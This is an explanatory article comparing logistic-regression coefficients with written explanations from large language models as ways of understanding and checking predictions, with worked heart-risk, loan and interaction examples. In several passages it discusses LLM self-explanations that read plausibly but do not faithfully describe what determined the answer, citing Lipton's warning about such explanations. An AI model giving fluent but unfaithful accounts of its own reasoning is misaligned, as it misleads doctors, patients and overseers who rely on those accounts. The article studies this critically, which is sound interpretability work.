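# Regression coefficients and language-model explanations: which makes a prediction easier to understand and check

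## Two kinds of explanation for a prediction

A prediction model uses the known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient has heart disease. The long-standing tool for yes-or-no questions is logistic regression, which gives each fact a numerical weight and adds the weights up. Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models this way and gave interpretability as a reason. In recent years, researchers have given the same kinds of facts to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM returns an answer and, on request, a paragraph of reasons.

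A regression's weights are the rule that produces its prediction, so anyone who has them can redo the calculation. An LLM's written explanation is much easier to read, but it describes a rule that is spread over billions of internal numbers and that the reader can't see. Researchers disagree about whether being easier to read makes up for not having weights to check, partly because they have different ideas of what an explanation is for.

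### One patient, two outputs

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned a heart patient's record into a short description and asked for a diagnosis with a detailed explanation. The patient is a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that is not typical of heart trouble ("non-anginal"). His blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar and resting heart trace (ECG) are normal, and exercise does not bring on chest pain. But he has a flat ST segment, a feature of the heart trace that can be a sign of poor blood supply.

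The table shows a paraphrase of the LLM's actual remarks beside a logistic regression for the same man. The regression's coefficients are made up for illustration and have no medical validity.

| Feature | Coefficient | Added for this patient | LLM's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.4 | −2.4 | none |
| Male | +1.2 | +1.2 | raises baseline risk |
| Aged 40 to 50, not younger | +0.4 | +0.4 | raises baseline risk |
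| Non-anginal pain, not typical angina | −1.0 | −1.0 | substantially lowers the probability |
| Flat ST segment | +1.3 | +1.3 | not strongly suggestive in isolation |
| Chest pain on exercise | +1.1 | 0 | absence is a favourable sign |
| Abnormal resting ECG | +0.4 | 0 | a normal one reduces suspicion |
| High fasting blood sugar | +0.5 | 0 | a normal level argues against diabetes |
| High blood pressure | +0.5 | 0 | normal pressure lowers the likelihood |
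| Borderline high cholesterol | +0.2 | 0 | normal cholesterol lowers the likelihood |
| Result | | −0.5, a risk of 38% | NO |

Mayne and colleagues pair this patient with a second man who has high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol but is otherwise identical. The high blood pressure adds 0.5 to the regression's score and the cholesterol adds 0.2, which raises the score from −0.5 to +0.2 and the risk from 38% to 55%. With a 50% cut-off, the answer changes from NO to YES. A reader who has only the LLM's paragraph knows that normal blood pressure and normal cholesterol both counted in the first man's favour, and can guess that the second man is at higher risk, but cannot tell whether the difference is enough to change the answer.

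### How each prediction comes about

To fit a logistic regression, an analyst gathers records of past patients whose diagnosis is already known and turns each feature into a number, such as 1 for male and 0 for female. The model then has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the probability of disease, the x's are the patient's features and the b's are the coefficients. The left-hand side is the *log-odds*. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. Fitting means finding the coefficients that make the recorded diagnoses most probable: the computer adds up log(p) for every patient who had the disease and log(1 − p) for every patient who did not, and adjusts the b's until the total stops rising. Outside a few degenerate cases there is only one peak to climb, so two analysts with the same data and settings end up with the same coefficients. To use the model,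 one adds up the score and converts it back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which turns −0.5 into 0.38.

Real tables are often longer than the one above. Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022), in *TabLLM*, fitted a logistic regression with 106 features to American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. A doctorate had a coefficient of 2.07, and schooling that ended at preschool had one of −2.39.

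An LLM works on text, so the record must first be converted to text, most simply with a template. *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Age is 25. Sex is male." Hegselmann and colleagues added a yes-or-no question about whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars. An LLM writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so they could take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and rescale them to sum to one. This can work without any fitting, because the model can draw on what its training text contained about education and income. They also tried adjusting the model on a few labelled examples.

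Later studies mostly ask the model for its prediction in words. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) listed 21 facts about a loan and asked for a repayment probability between 0 and 1 with a brief explanation. Mayne and colleagues asked for an assessment, a list of the most important factors, a confidence level (low, medium or high) and an answer, sometimes putting the answer first and sometimes the reasons. In either order, the reasons are more generated text rather than a record of the calculation, and how closely they match it has to be tested by experiment.

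### The vocabulary of explanation

An explanation can cover the *whole model* or *one case*. The coefficients in the table apply to every patient the regression scores. The LLM's paragraph explains a prediction for one man, and the weight it gives to a flat ST segment might be different for a 70-year-old woman.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the prediction. Mayne and colleagues illustrate it with two patients who differ only in age and get opposite answers from an LLM. Age evidently mattered, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, and it varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical terms in a diagnosis may convince a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed.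 Neither property makes the prediction correct, since even a faithful explanation can be describing bad reasoning.

The second heart patient is a *counterfactual input*, a record with one or a few features changed to see whether the prediction changes too. Researchers can use such inputs to measure *simulatability*, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. A person with the coefficient table can always work out the model's prediction for the second patient. For the LLM, one has to show people the first case and the reasons, then count how often they correctly guess the next answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, note that one can treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. Lipton uses the word more strictly, for a model that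 a person can work through from input to output in reasonable time.

Researchers often use *SHAP* to get numbers from a model that has no coefficients. It divides one prediction into a contribution from each feature, measured against a typical case, by replacing features with typical values in many combinations and recording how the output changes. For a regression with unrelated features, this takes only simple arithmetic. If 70% of the patients are men, being male contributes 1.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.36 to our patient's log-odds. An LLM has to be run many times, and AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 model calls to explain the prediction for a single loan.

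The last two terms describe the quality of the predictions. *AUROC* is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On the loan data, AlMarri and colleagues measured 0.73 for LightGBM, a model made of many small decision trees, meaning that it rated a repaid loan above a defaulted one about 73 times in 100. The best of their three LLMs reached 0.67, but these were small open models from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current ones. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 38 of every 100 patients given a 38% risk should have the disease. Halving every risk from such a model would make its probabilities too low, but its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking wouldn't change.

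### Who prefers which, and why

Rudin (2018) takes the strictest position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. When a decision could lead to someone losing their health or liberty, she wants developers to use models that people can interpret directly, instead of attaching explanations to black boxes, which are models that are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be an equivalent model, so the black box would be unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%.

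Rudin also argues that a readable model makes omissions easier to notice. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know they need to. A table of coefficients would show the omission. She adds that readable models need not be less accurate, reporting that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and reading the results and correcting the data brought larger gains.

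Rudin was writing about *surrogate models*, which are simpler models built to imitate another model. An LLM that writes its own reasons is not quite a surrogate model, but her argument partly applies, since a few hundred words cannot reproduce everything the LLM would do with every patient. This shows only that the explanation is incomplete, and an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues defend LLM explanations on roughly this ground, arguing that they help an observer predict the model's behaviour even though some of them mislead.

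Lipton argues that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep neural networks, because interpretability covers several properties. One is whether a person can work through the whole model, which makes it "simulatable". A regression with hundreds of features fails this test, as a network does. Another is whether each part has an intuitive meaning. Heavily engineered inputs remove that meaning, and even with plain inputs a weight can depend on which other features are included. In a model of flu risk, for example, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton gives linear models a clear advantage only on the third property, whether we understand the fitting procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties, and *Shedding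 Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) likewise does not count every linear regression as simulatable.

Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their titles suggest. Rudin recommends sparse models because people can handle about seven items at once, so a list of 106 coefficients would hardly satisfy her either. Lipton warned, years before chatbots became common, that a system trained to produce human-sounding explanations may give plausible ones that do not describe its decisions. He compared this to admissions officers who credit "leadership" for choices that reflect racial or gender discrimination.

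*Grounding AI Explanations in Experience* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues for prose explanations on the grounds that busy doctors can't use coefficients and importance scores, which "need significant expert analysis". That seems right, since few patients, and probably not every doctor, could say what +1.3 on the log-odds scale means for a patient. Shao and colleagues built a system in which LLMs write and revise their own prediction rules, and had doctors score its explanations from 1 to 10 on clarity, logic, medical soundness and balance. The explanations scored well, and higher than those from a regression. But an LLM had first turned the regression's coefficients into prose, so the experiment did not test whether doctors find prose more useful than the coefficients themselves.

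It also produced a result that counts against judging explanations by how they read. On a dataset about blood clots from catheters, the LLM Qwen3-235B, working alone, was right about only 21% of the test patients, but its explanations still averaged between 7.5 and 8.8 on the four scales. Shao and colleagues conclude that there is no direct link between how well a model predicts and how well its explanations score.

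Herrewijnen and colleagues make a more cautious case. They would use an LLM to translate a faithful but technical explanation into words a non-expert can act on, with checks for omissions and invented causes. They think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that in high-stakes settings a fluent but unfaithful one may be worse than none.

These positions answer different questions, so they are easier to judge separately. For the man with the flat ST segment, the first question is how much of the rule each output discloses, and the second is whether what it discloses is true of the model that made the prediction. The third is whether a statistician, a cardiologist, the patient, or nobody can check it. The fourth is how readers use it, including whether a well-written paragraph leads them to accept a wrong answer.

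## What a regression coefficient tells the reader

To make a coefficient on the log-odds scale easier to use, a reader can turn it into a factor that multiplies the odds. The logistic regression formula, written compactly with β₀ for the starting value and βᵢ for each coefficient, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ

Taking the exponential of both sides removes the logarithm and turns the sum into a product:

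p / (1 − p) = e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂) × …

The left-hand side is now the odds. If x₁ rises by one unit while the other features stay the same, only the factor e^(β₁x₁) changes. It is multiplied by e^β₁, and so are the odds. We call e^β₁ the *odds ratio*. In the made-up heart model, the coefficient of 1.3 for a flat ST segment gives an odds ratio of about 3.7 for every patient.

The same coefficient can change the probability by different amounts for different patients. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two people, Alice and Bob. The feature in the example has a coefficient of ln 5, about 1.61, so one more unit multiplies the odds by 5. Alice starts with a risk of 10%, so her odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 0.556, which convert back to a risk of 0.556/1.556, or 35.7%. Bob's risk rises from 25% to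 62.5%. If a risk of 50% or more counts as high, the extra unit makes Bob high-risk but not Alice. The last row of the table adds someone who was already at 90%.

| Starting risk | Odds | Odds × 5 | New risk | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Alice) | 0.111 | 0.556 | 35.7% | +25.7 |
| 25% (Bob) | 0.333 | 1.667 | 62.5% | +37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 | 97.8% | +7.8 |

All three people have the same coefficient, but each would need to know their starting risk and do some arithmetic to work out the result.

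### A complete rule in clinical use

Calculating a prediction from regression coefficients is tedious, but it always gives the model's exact answer. One example is PREDICT, a model that New Zealand doctors use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart attack, stroke and related disease. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues fitted it to the records of 401,752 people, of whom 15,386 went on to have such an event (*Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, 2018). It has separate equations for women and men, each with 12 predictors and three interaction terms, which let the effect of one predictor depend on another.

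PREDICT is a Cox regression, which is similar to logistic regression but also accounts for when events happen. It builds its score in the same way, except that the exponential of a coefficient is a *hazard ratio*, the factor by which the rate of events changes. Pylypchuk and colleagues work through the calculation for one patient by hand. She is a 55-year-old European woman with diabetes, an ex-smoker who takes blood pressure drugs and has a systolic blood pressure of 135. Age, blood pressure, cholesterol and neighbourhood deprivation enter the equation as differences from the average woman's values.

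| Term | Added to her score |
|---|---|
| Age (about a year below average) | −0.086 |
| Neighbourhood deprivation (average) | +0.001 |
| Ex-smoker | +0.087 |
| Diabetes | +0.545 |
| Blood pressure (6 above average) | +0.082 |
| Cholesterol ratio (1.3 above average) | +0.156 |
| Takes blood pressure drugs | +0.340 |
| Three interaction terms together | +0.003 |
| Total | 1.128 |

A woman with a score of zero has a 98.317% chance of going five years without an event. For this patient, the predicted risk is 1 − 0.98317^(e^1.128), or 5.11%. Anyone with the published coefficients can recalculate the risk for different inputs and get the same answer each time. The equation predicts a risk of 2.9% if she didn't have diabetes, and 8.6% if she still smoked.

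The coefficients also come with a measure of their uncertainty. Diabetes has a hazard ratio of 1.72 for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.61 to 1.85, so the estimate is fairly precise. A family history of early heart disease has a ratio of 1.14 for men (1.08 to 1.21) but only 1.05 for women (0.97 to 1.12). The women's interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so a careful reader would not conclude much from that term.

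Health New Zealand's *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2025) gives the current equations, which now include body mass index (BMI), and calculations worked by hand for four patients. Any change to an equation creates a new version with its own identifier, and clinics must record which equation produced each score. Publishing the coefficients also lets readers find errors by comparing pages. One worked example gives the coefficient for men with a BMI of 40 or more as 0.799261, while the main table gives 0.3799261. The error doesn't affect the example's result, because the patient has a BMI of 23 and the coefficient doesn't apply to him.

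Readers can also use coefficients to find mistakes in prose. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) gave a full verbal explanation of PREDICT, which they drafted with an AI tool and then checked by hand. One sentence puts the extra risk of ex-smokers at 15–25%. The published coefficients give hazard ratios of 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, so the extra risk is 8–9%. The paper prints the same ratios a few lines later. Without the coefficients, a reader would have no reason to doubt the 15–25% figure.

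Merry and colleagues wrote the explanation to illustrate a test for whether a model is *inherently explainable*. To pass, a model needs claims about what each part does and how the parts combine, each supported by evidence that the intended audience accepts. PREDICT passes with one claim for each of its 12 predictors, four for groups such as demographics and treatment, and one for the whole model. A regression with 10,000 features probably fails because, although each coefficient is easy to describe, saying that all 10,000 add up doesn't explain why the model makes its predictions.

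A complete rule can also be wrong. Merry and colleagues point out that their test checks only whether an explanation is true of the model, and that a fully explained model may have little to do with the real world. Pylypchuk and colleagues found a mild case of this in the standard American heart-risk equations. The coefficients are also public, which allowed the researchers to test the equations on their New Zealand patients. The equations overestimated risk by 62% in women and 41% in men.

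### Why a coefficient is not an effect

In the patient's table, taking blood pressure drugs adds 0.340 to her score, a hazard ratio of 1.40. This is not the effect of the drugs, so it doesn't imply that she could cut her risk by stopping them.

The coefficient compares women who take the drugs with women of the same blood pressure, age and so on who don't. A woman who needs drugs to get down to 135 has probably had higher pressure for years, and her doctor prescribed them because she was already at risk. Taking the drugs is therefore a useful sign of higher risk, even if they protect her. Merry and colleagues give the same explanation, and the problem is usually called *confounding by indication*.

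*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes a common but less obvious version of the mistake. Medical papers list all the coefficients from one model in one table, often the second in the paper, which encourages readers to interpret them all in the same way. A researcher may have chosen the model's features so that one coefficient, say for blood pressure, estimates a causal effect, but the other coefficients in the table usually don't estimate one.

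A table of regression coefficients doesn't show whether each one is a feature's full effect or only part of it. Suppose obesity raises blood pressure by 10 mm Hg, each 10 mm Hg adds 0.2 to a risk score, and obesity adds another 0.3 in other ways. A linear regression with both features gives blood pressure a coefficient of 0.2 per 10 mm Hg, which is its full effect if nothing else influences both blood pressure and the score. Obesity gets a coefficient of 0.3, because the regression compares obese and non-obese people who have the same blood pressure. That is only part of its effect, because becoming obese also raises a person's blood pressure, so their score goes up by 0.5 in total.

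The BMI coefficients for women in the current PREDICT equations may understate the risk from moderate obesity, because the equation also includes blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, through which excess weight does much of its damage. Compared with women of normal weight, the coefficient is −0.017 for women with a BMI between 30 and 35, +0.034 for those between 35 and 40, and +0.320 for those above 40.

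Adding more features doesn't solve this. A single model adjusts each coefficient for all the other features, but *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* notes that the right adjustment for one feature can be wrong for another. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a second feature generally takes a second model. A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, calls the coefficients of the adjustment features "not worth reporting".

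That advice makes sense for a study of one treatment, but readers of a prediction model need all the coefficients to recompute a risk. The patient's 0.340 is right for predicting what will happen to her, but she and her doctor can't use it to decide whether she should stop her pills. This is a problem because patients and doctors usually want a prediction in order to decide what to do.

### Why signs and sizes shift

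In Lipton's flu example, a coefficient's sign depended on which other features the model included, and something similar happens with real data. For men who take antithrombotic drugs, such as aspirin, PREDICT has a hazard ratio of 1.10, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.17. Pylypchuk and colleagues also added this feature to the American equations, using the same men, and got 0.89, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.96. The two intervals lie on opposite sides of 1. The second model accounts for the other risk factors differently and predicts a narrower set of events, which excludes heart failure, for example. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could easily take it for a fact about aspirin, though neither number is a mistake.

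A coefficient's sign can also flip even when the outcome stays the same, if two features are correlated. In this invented example, a bank gives most of its large loans to people with high incomes. The cells show how many borrowers default.

| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 180 of 900 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| High income | 5 of 100 (5%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Everyone | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) | 102 of 1,000 (10.2%) |

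Large loans are riskier at either level of income. But in a logistic regression that includes only loan size, the coefficient for a large loan is about −0.7, because a large loan is mostly a sign of a high income. Adding income to the model changes the coefficient to about +0.5. Both models describe the data correctly. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses a classic medical case in which half the patients die with or without treatment, and the benefit of treatment appears only when the analysis accounts for sex.

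When two features are nearly identical, the data may not determine how to split the weight between them. If a record contains blood pressure from both arms, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same predictions as 1.4 and −0.4, and a slightly different sample of patients could change the fit from one pair to the other. Partial overlap causes a less obvious problem. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* considers models that include several measures of a person's social position. Each coefficient reflects only what is unique to its measure, so a reader who takes the coefficients as the separate effects of social position misses what the measures share, which may be the most important part.

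The size of a coefficient is easier to misread than its sign, because size depends on the unit. In the women's equation, the coefficient is 0.623 for current smoking and 0.0137 for systolic blood pressure. The second looks negligible because it is for a single mm Hg, while the first is for the whole difference between smoking and never having smoked. For a woman of average age who takes no blood pressure drugs, an extra 40 mm Hg adds 0.546, almost exactly as much as diabetes. Pylypchuk and colleagues give the hazard ratio per 10 mm Hg in one table and the coefficient per 1 mm Hg in another, so even readers of the original paper have to check the unit.

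Odds ratios are also *non-collapsible*: they can change when a model gains or loses a feature that is uncorrelated with the one of interest. Suppose half of a population is like Alice and half is like Bob, and the feature of interest is equally common in both halves. The average risk is 17.5% without the feature and 49.1% with it, so the odds increase from 0.212 to 0.965, a ratio of 4.55. Yet each person's odds increase by a factor of 5. A model's odds ratio for the feature will be 5 if the model includes the difference between the two groups and 4.55 if it leaves that difference out.

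The gap comes from averaging probabilities and then converting the averages to odds, not from a distorted comparison as in the loan example. It widens as people become less alike. If the two groups start at 2% and 80%, the factor of 5 shrinks to about 1.6. Pooling doesn't affect changes in probability in this way: the average rise for Alice and Bob is 31.6 percentage points whether or not they are pooled. Two published models can therefore have different coefficients for the same feature even if their predictions don't conflict for anyone.

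### How readers fare with coefficients

Dervovic and colleagues tested whether people who work with such models can use the coefficients. They sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their employer, the bank JP Morgan, and analysed the responses of the 36 who got through the training examples and answered enough of the questions. Each question showed two small models, each with a starting value and two coefficients, along with each model's output for one case. One feature then changed, and participants had to say whether each output would go up or down, and whether by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or answer "don't know".

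One of the models was a logistic regression and the other was a *linearised* version of it, the remedy that Dervovic and colleagues propose. The linearised version converts scores to probabilities with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, instead of an S-shaped curve. The best-fitting line of this kind has a slope of about 1/5.2, so dividing a coefficient by 5.2 gives a change in probability that is the same for everyone. A coefficient of ln 5 adds 31 percentage points, which takes Alice from 10% to 41% and Bob from 25% to 56%. Alice ends below 50% and Bob above it, as they did under the logistic regression.

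Participants could usually tell the direction of the change from either model, since it follows from the sign of the coefficient. They did slightly better with the linearised version (95% confidence interval 3 to 16 percentage points). For the size of the change, the linearised version's advantage was much larger, between 23 and 50 points. With the logistic model, participants most often answered "don't know", less often gave a wrong answer, and only rarely gave the right one. Most found neither model easy to use, and only one preferred the logistic model.

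Dervovic and colleagues go beyond their survey's evidence when they conclude that skilled people cannot reliably reproduce what a small logistic regression does, because they deliberately didn't tell participants what kind of models they were looking at. Someone who assumes that an unlabelled list of coefficients adds up to a probability will be right about the linearised model and wrong about the logistic one. The result is still worrying for anyone who plans to publish coefficients without instructions, but it provides little evidence about how a reader with the formula and a calculator would do.

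On public credit and bankruptcy data, linearising barely affected how well the models ranked cases, typically lowering AUROC by 0.003 or less, and made calibration slightly worse. But it turns any predicted risk below about 7% into 0 and any above about 93% into 100%. At least three quarters of the PREDICT patients had a predicted risk of 6% or less, so a linearised model with similar risks would predict zero risk for most of them.

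Coefficients can be difficult to understand even without the S-shaped curve. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with the help of an ordinary linear regression model, where each coefficient is an amount of money. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, and the model had either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

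People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients guessed worse than those who saw none. Seeing a simple model didn't make people follow it more closely on typical apartments, although they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions.

The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The coefficients showed exactly where the error came from but, surprisingly, participants who could see them corrected the price less than participants who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates departed from the model's.

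Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd apartment. In a later experiment they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage nearly disappeared. People also did better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. So the coefficients seem to have distracted people rather than misled them, and there are simple ways to help. But the participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to price a dozen apartments, and a statistician with a week to examine a model would probably use its coefficients very differently.

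### The reasons people ordinarily give

*From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations* (Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai, 2025) examines how doctors and patients explain things to each other, using transcripts of Norwegian consultations and a Swedish medical textbook. Speakers supported a judgement with at most three facts, rather than listing everything that counted, and rarely stated the general rule that connected the facts to the judgement. For example, one doctor wanted an X-ray of a patient's lungs because the oxygen level in the blood was "a bit lower than one would expect". The doctor did not add that low oxygen can be a sign of lung disease, because the word "lower" was enough to suggest it. The sample included only four conversations, but the pattern will be familiar to most people who have seen a doctor.

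A faithful list of contributions includes every feature, however minor, and gives a number where a person would say "quite high". Berman and colleagues tried to make the explanations more like a person's for a tool that Swedish clinics use, which predicts the results of back surgery with regression models. Their version shows up to three factors in the patient's favour and three against, in phrases such as "relatively mild back pain", and the reader can ask for more. It gives the general rule only on request, for example that less back pain goes with a chance of success up to 13 percentage points higher.

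These short phrases follow from the coefficients. If a patient has less pain than average and this raises the prediction, the coefficient for pain must be negative, so the model must favour milder pain in every other patient too. A reader can always correctly infer this from "relatively mild back pain". The "up to" figures also have a mathematical basis. In logistic regression, the curve is never steeper than 1/4, so one unit of a feature can change the probability by at most a quarter of its coefficient. For a coefficient of ln 5, that limit is 40 percentage points, not far above Bob's 37.5.

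The reader can no longer redo the calculation, because the display leaves out the exact contributions and does not account for the curve. Readers can also still mistake the listed factors for causes. For one example patient, the tool lists "treated at university hospital" among the negative factors. This may be because university hospitals get more difficult cases, but a patient could reasonably take the phrase as advice to go elsewhere. Berman and colleagues chose to have the tool describe only statistical patterns, because a causal explanation that sounded better might misrepresent how the model works.

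Four orthopaedic surgeons, one of them a co-author, tried an early version and seemed to understand the phrases as intended. The model had assumed a straight-line link between age and satisfaction, and the explanation was clear enough for one surgeon to notice this and ask whether the link was really "a curve rather than linear".

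## Interactions between features and what they add to accuracy

The surgeon's question about age exposed a limit in how the model treated a single feature. A plain regression is also limited in how it treats combinations, because it adds each feature's contribution regardless of the others. In the made-up heart model, a flat ST segment adds 1.3 to the score whether or not the patient gets chest pain on exercise, although a cardiologist might worry much more about the two together. The LLM's assessment of the same patient seemed to allow for this, since it described a flat ST segment as not strongly suggestive in isolation, but it didn't specify which other finding would make the segment more suggestive, or by how much.

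A regression can let the effect of one feature depend on the value of another, as PREDICT does, but only if the analyst adds an interaction term. An LLM can combine features without anyone specifying which ones. If this leads to better predictions, it may be a reason to use an LLM even though it doesn't provide coefficients.

### Product terms

The usual way to add an interaction to a regression is to multiply the two features together and treat the product as a new feature. For two yes-or-no features, A and B, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the model becomes

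log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB

The product AB equals 1 only for people who have both features, so the model adds β₃ only for them. The table uses β₀ = −3, β₁ = β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 1.5.

| | Score without product term | Risk | Score with product term | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | −3 | 4.7% | −3 | 4.7% |
| A only | −2 | 11.9% | −2 | 11.9% |
| B only | −2 | 11.9% | −2 | 11.9% |
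| Both | −1 | 26.9% | +0.5 | 62.2% |

Anyone who has the second model's coefficients can work out how much the effect of feature A depends on B. Feature A multiplies the odds by e¹, or 2.7, in people without B, and by e²·⁵, or 12.2, in people with B.

Even without a product term, A adds 7.2 percentage points for people without B and 15.0 points for people with B, for the same reason that Alice's and Bob's risks rose by different amounts. So whether two features interact depends on the scale. The model without the product term has an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds. With the product term, A still adds 7.2 points for people without B, but it adds 50.3 points for people with B.

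A cut-off can make simple addition look even more like an interaction. Suppose a clinic uses the model without a product term and refers everyone whose risk is above 20%. It refers nobody who has only A or only B, but everyone who has both. Someone who saw only the referrals might conclude that the model gives extra weight to the combination, although it only adds the separate effects of A and B. The same mistake is easy to make with an LLM that answers YES or NO.

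Adding a product term also changes what the other coefficients mean. A's coefficient of 1 now describes only people without B. If the analyst instead codes B as 1 for absent and 0 for present, every prediction stays the same, but A's coefficient becomes 2.5 and the product's becomes −1.5. A reader who looks only at A's row would see an odds ratio of 2.7 under the first coding and 12.2 under the second. When the product includes a measurement such as blood pressure, the other variable's coefficient applies only at a blood pressure of zero, which nobody has. PREDICT avoids this by measuring age and blood pressure as differences from their averages.

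### Which combinations to include

A model with 20 features has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. Including every pair would expand a table of 20 coefficients to 210, which few people could take in. Choosing pairs by testing them is also risky, because at the usual 5% significance level, 190 tests would flag nine or ten pairs by chance even if no features interacted. Data on combinations can be scarce too. If 10% of patients have one condition, 10% have another and the two are unrelated, a study of 1,000 patients will include only about ten people with both.

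Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) note in *SAILS* that single-feature effects and pairwise interactions are in many cases enough to describe a function of many variables, so interactions among three features may often be unnecessary. But multiplying two features together captures only one form of interaction between them. In one of their examples, electricity use follows one curve over the day on weekdays and a different curve at weekends. Multiplying the hour by a weekend indicator can change the slope of a straight line, but it can't replace one curve with another.

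The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a compromise between a plain regression and a model that nobody can read. It replaces each coefficient with a curve and adds a small number of terms for pairs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

To fit the curves, the computer starts with flat lines and goes through the features in turn, many times. At each turn it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. A standard procedure called FAST then looks for the pairs that would reduce the remaining errors most, and the analyst decides how many to keep. The score is still a sum, so a reader can look up each contribution and redo the calculation, but the reader now needs a graph for each feature and a two-way grid for each pair instead of one number per row.

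FAST considers only pairs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes TabDistill, which gets its candidate interactions from a more powerful model, TabPFN. TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model* trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, so it can use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the remaining rows without further training. It is not an LLM and has no information about what the columns mean. For each record, TabDistill hides various subsets of the features and measures how TabPFN's prediction changes. This identifies groups of up to three features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The groups identified most often become terms in an EBM, which makes the final predictions without TabPFN.

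Jia and colleagues tried this on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features, and ranked nine ways of choosing interactions by how well the resulting EBM predicted. TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52 on tasks with a numerical outcome, against 4.64 for FAST, and 3.05 against 3.81 on classification tasks. Ranks show which method tends to predict better but not by how much, so the gain in accuracy could be small.

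They also compared whole models on one collection of numerical prediction tasks. TabPFN itself had the best average rank (1.63), followed by the EBM with four of TabDistill's interactions (2.26), the tree-based model XGBoost (3.30), and ordinary linear regression (4.33). On small tables like these, an analyst can apparently get much of the benefit of a flexible model and still have individual terms to read. The interactions don't account for all of the EBM's advantage over linear regression, since an EBM also fits curves where linear regression fits straight lines.

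The list of chosen interactions can also change with the number of samples used in the search. When Jia and colleagues reduced that number from 500 to 400, only 75% of TabDistill's choices and 60% of FAST's stayed the same. A doctor who reads such a model should therefore be cautious about concluding that the listed pairs are the ones that matter in the body.

### How LLMs combine features

Nearly all LLMs are *transformers*, networks that process text in layers. Each layer updates the network's representation of every word using the representations of other words, and how much one word affects another depends on both of them. "Flat ST segment" can therefore influence the answer differently when the record also mentions chest pain on exercise. Nobody has to specify this interaction in advance; the model may have learned it from medical text that discusses the two findings together.

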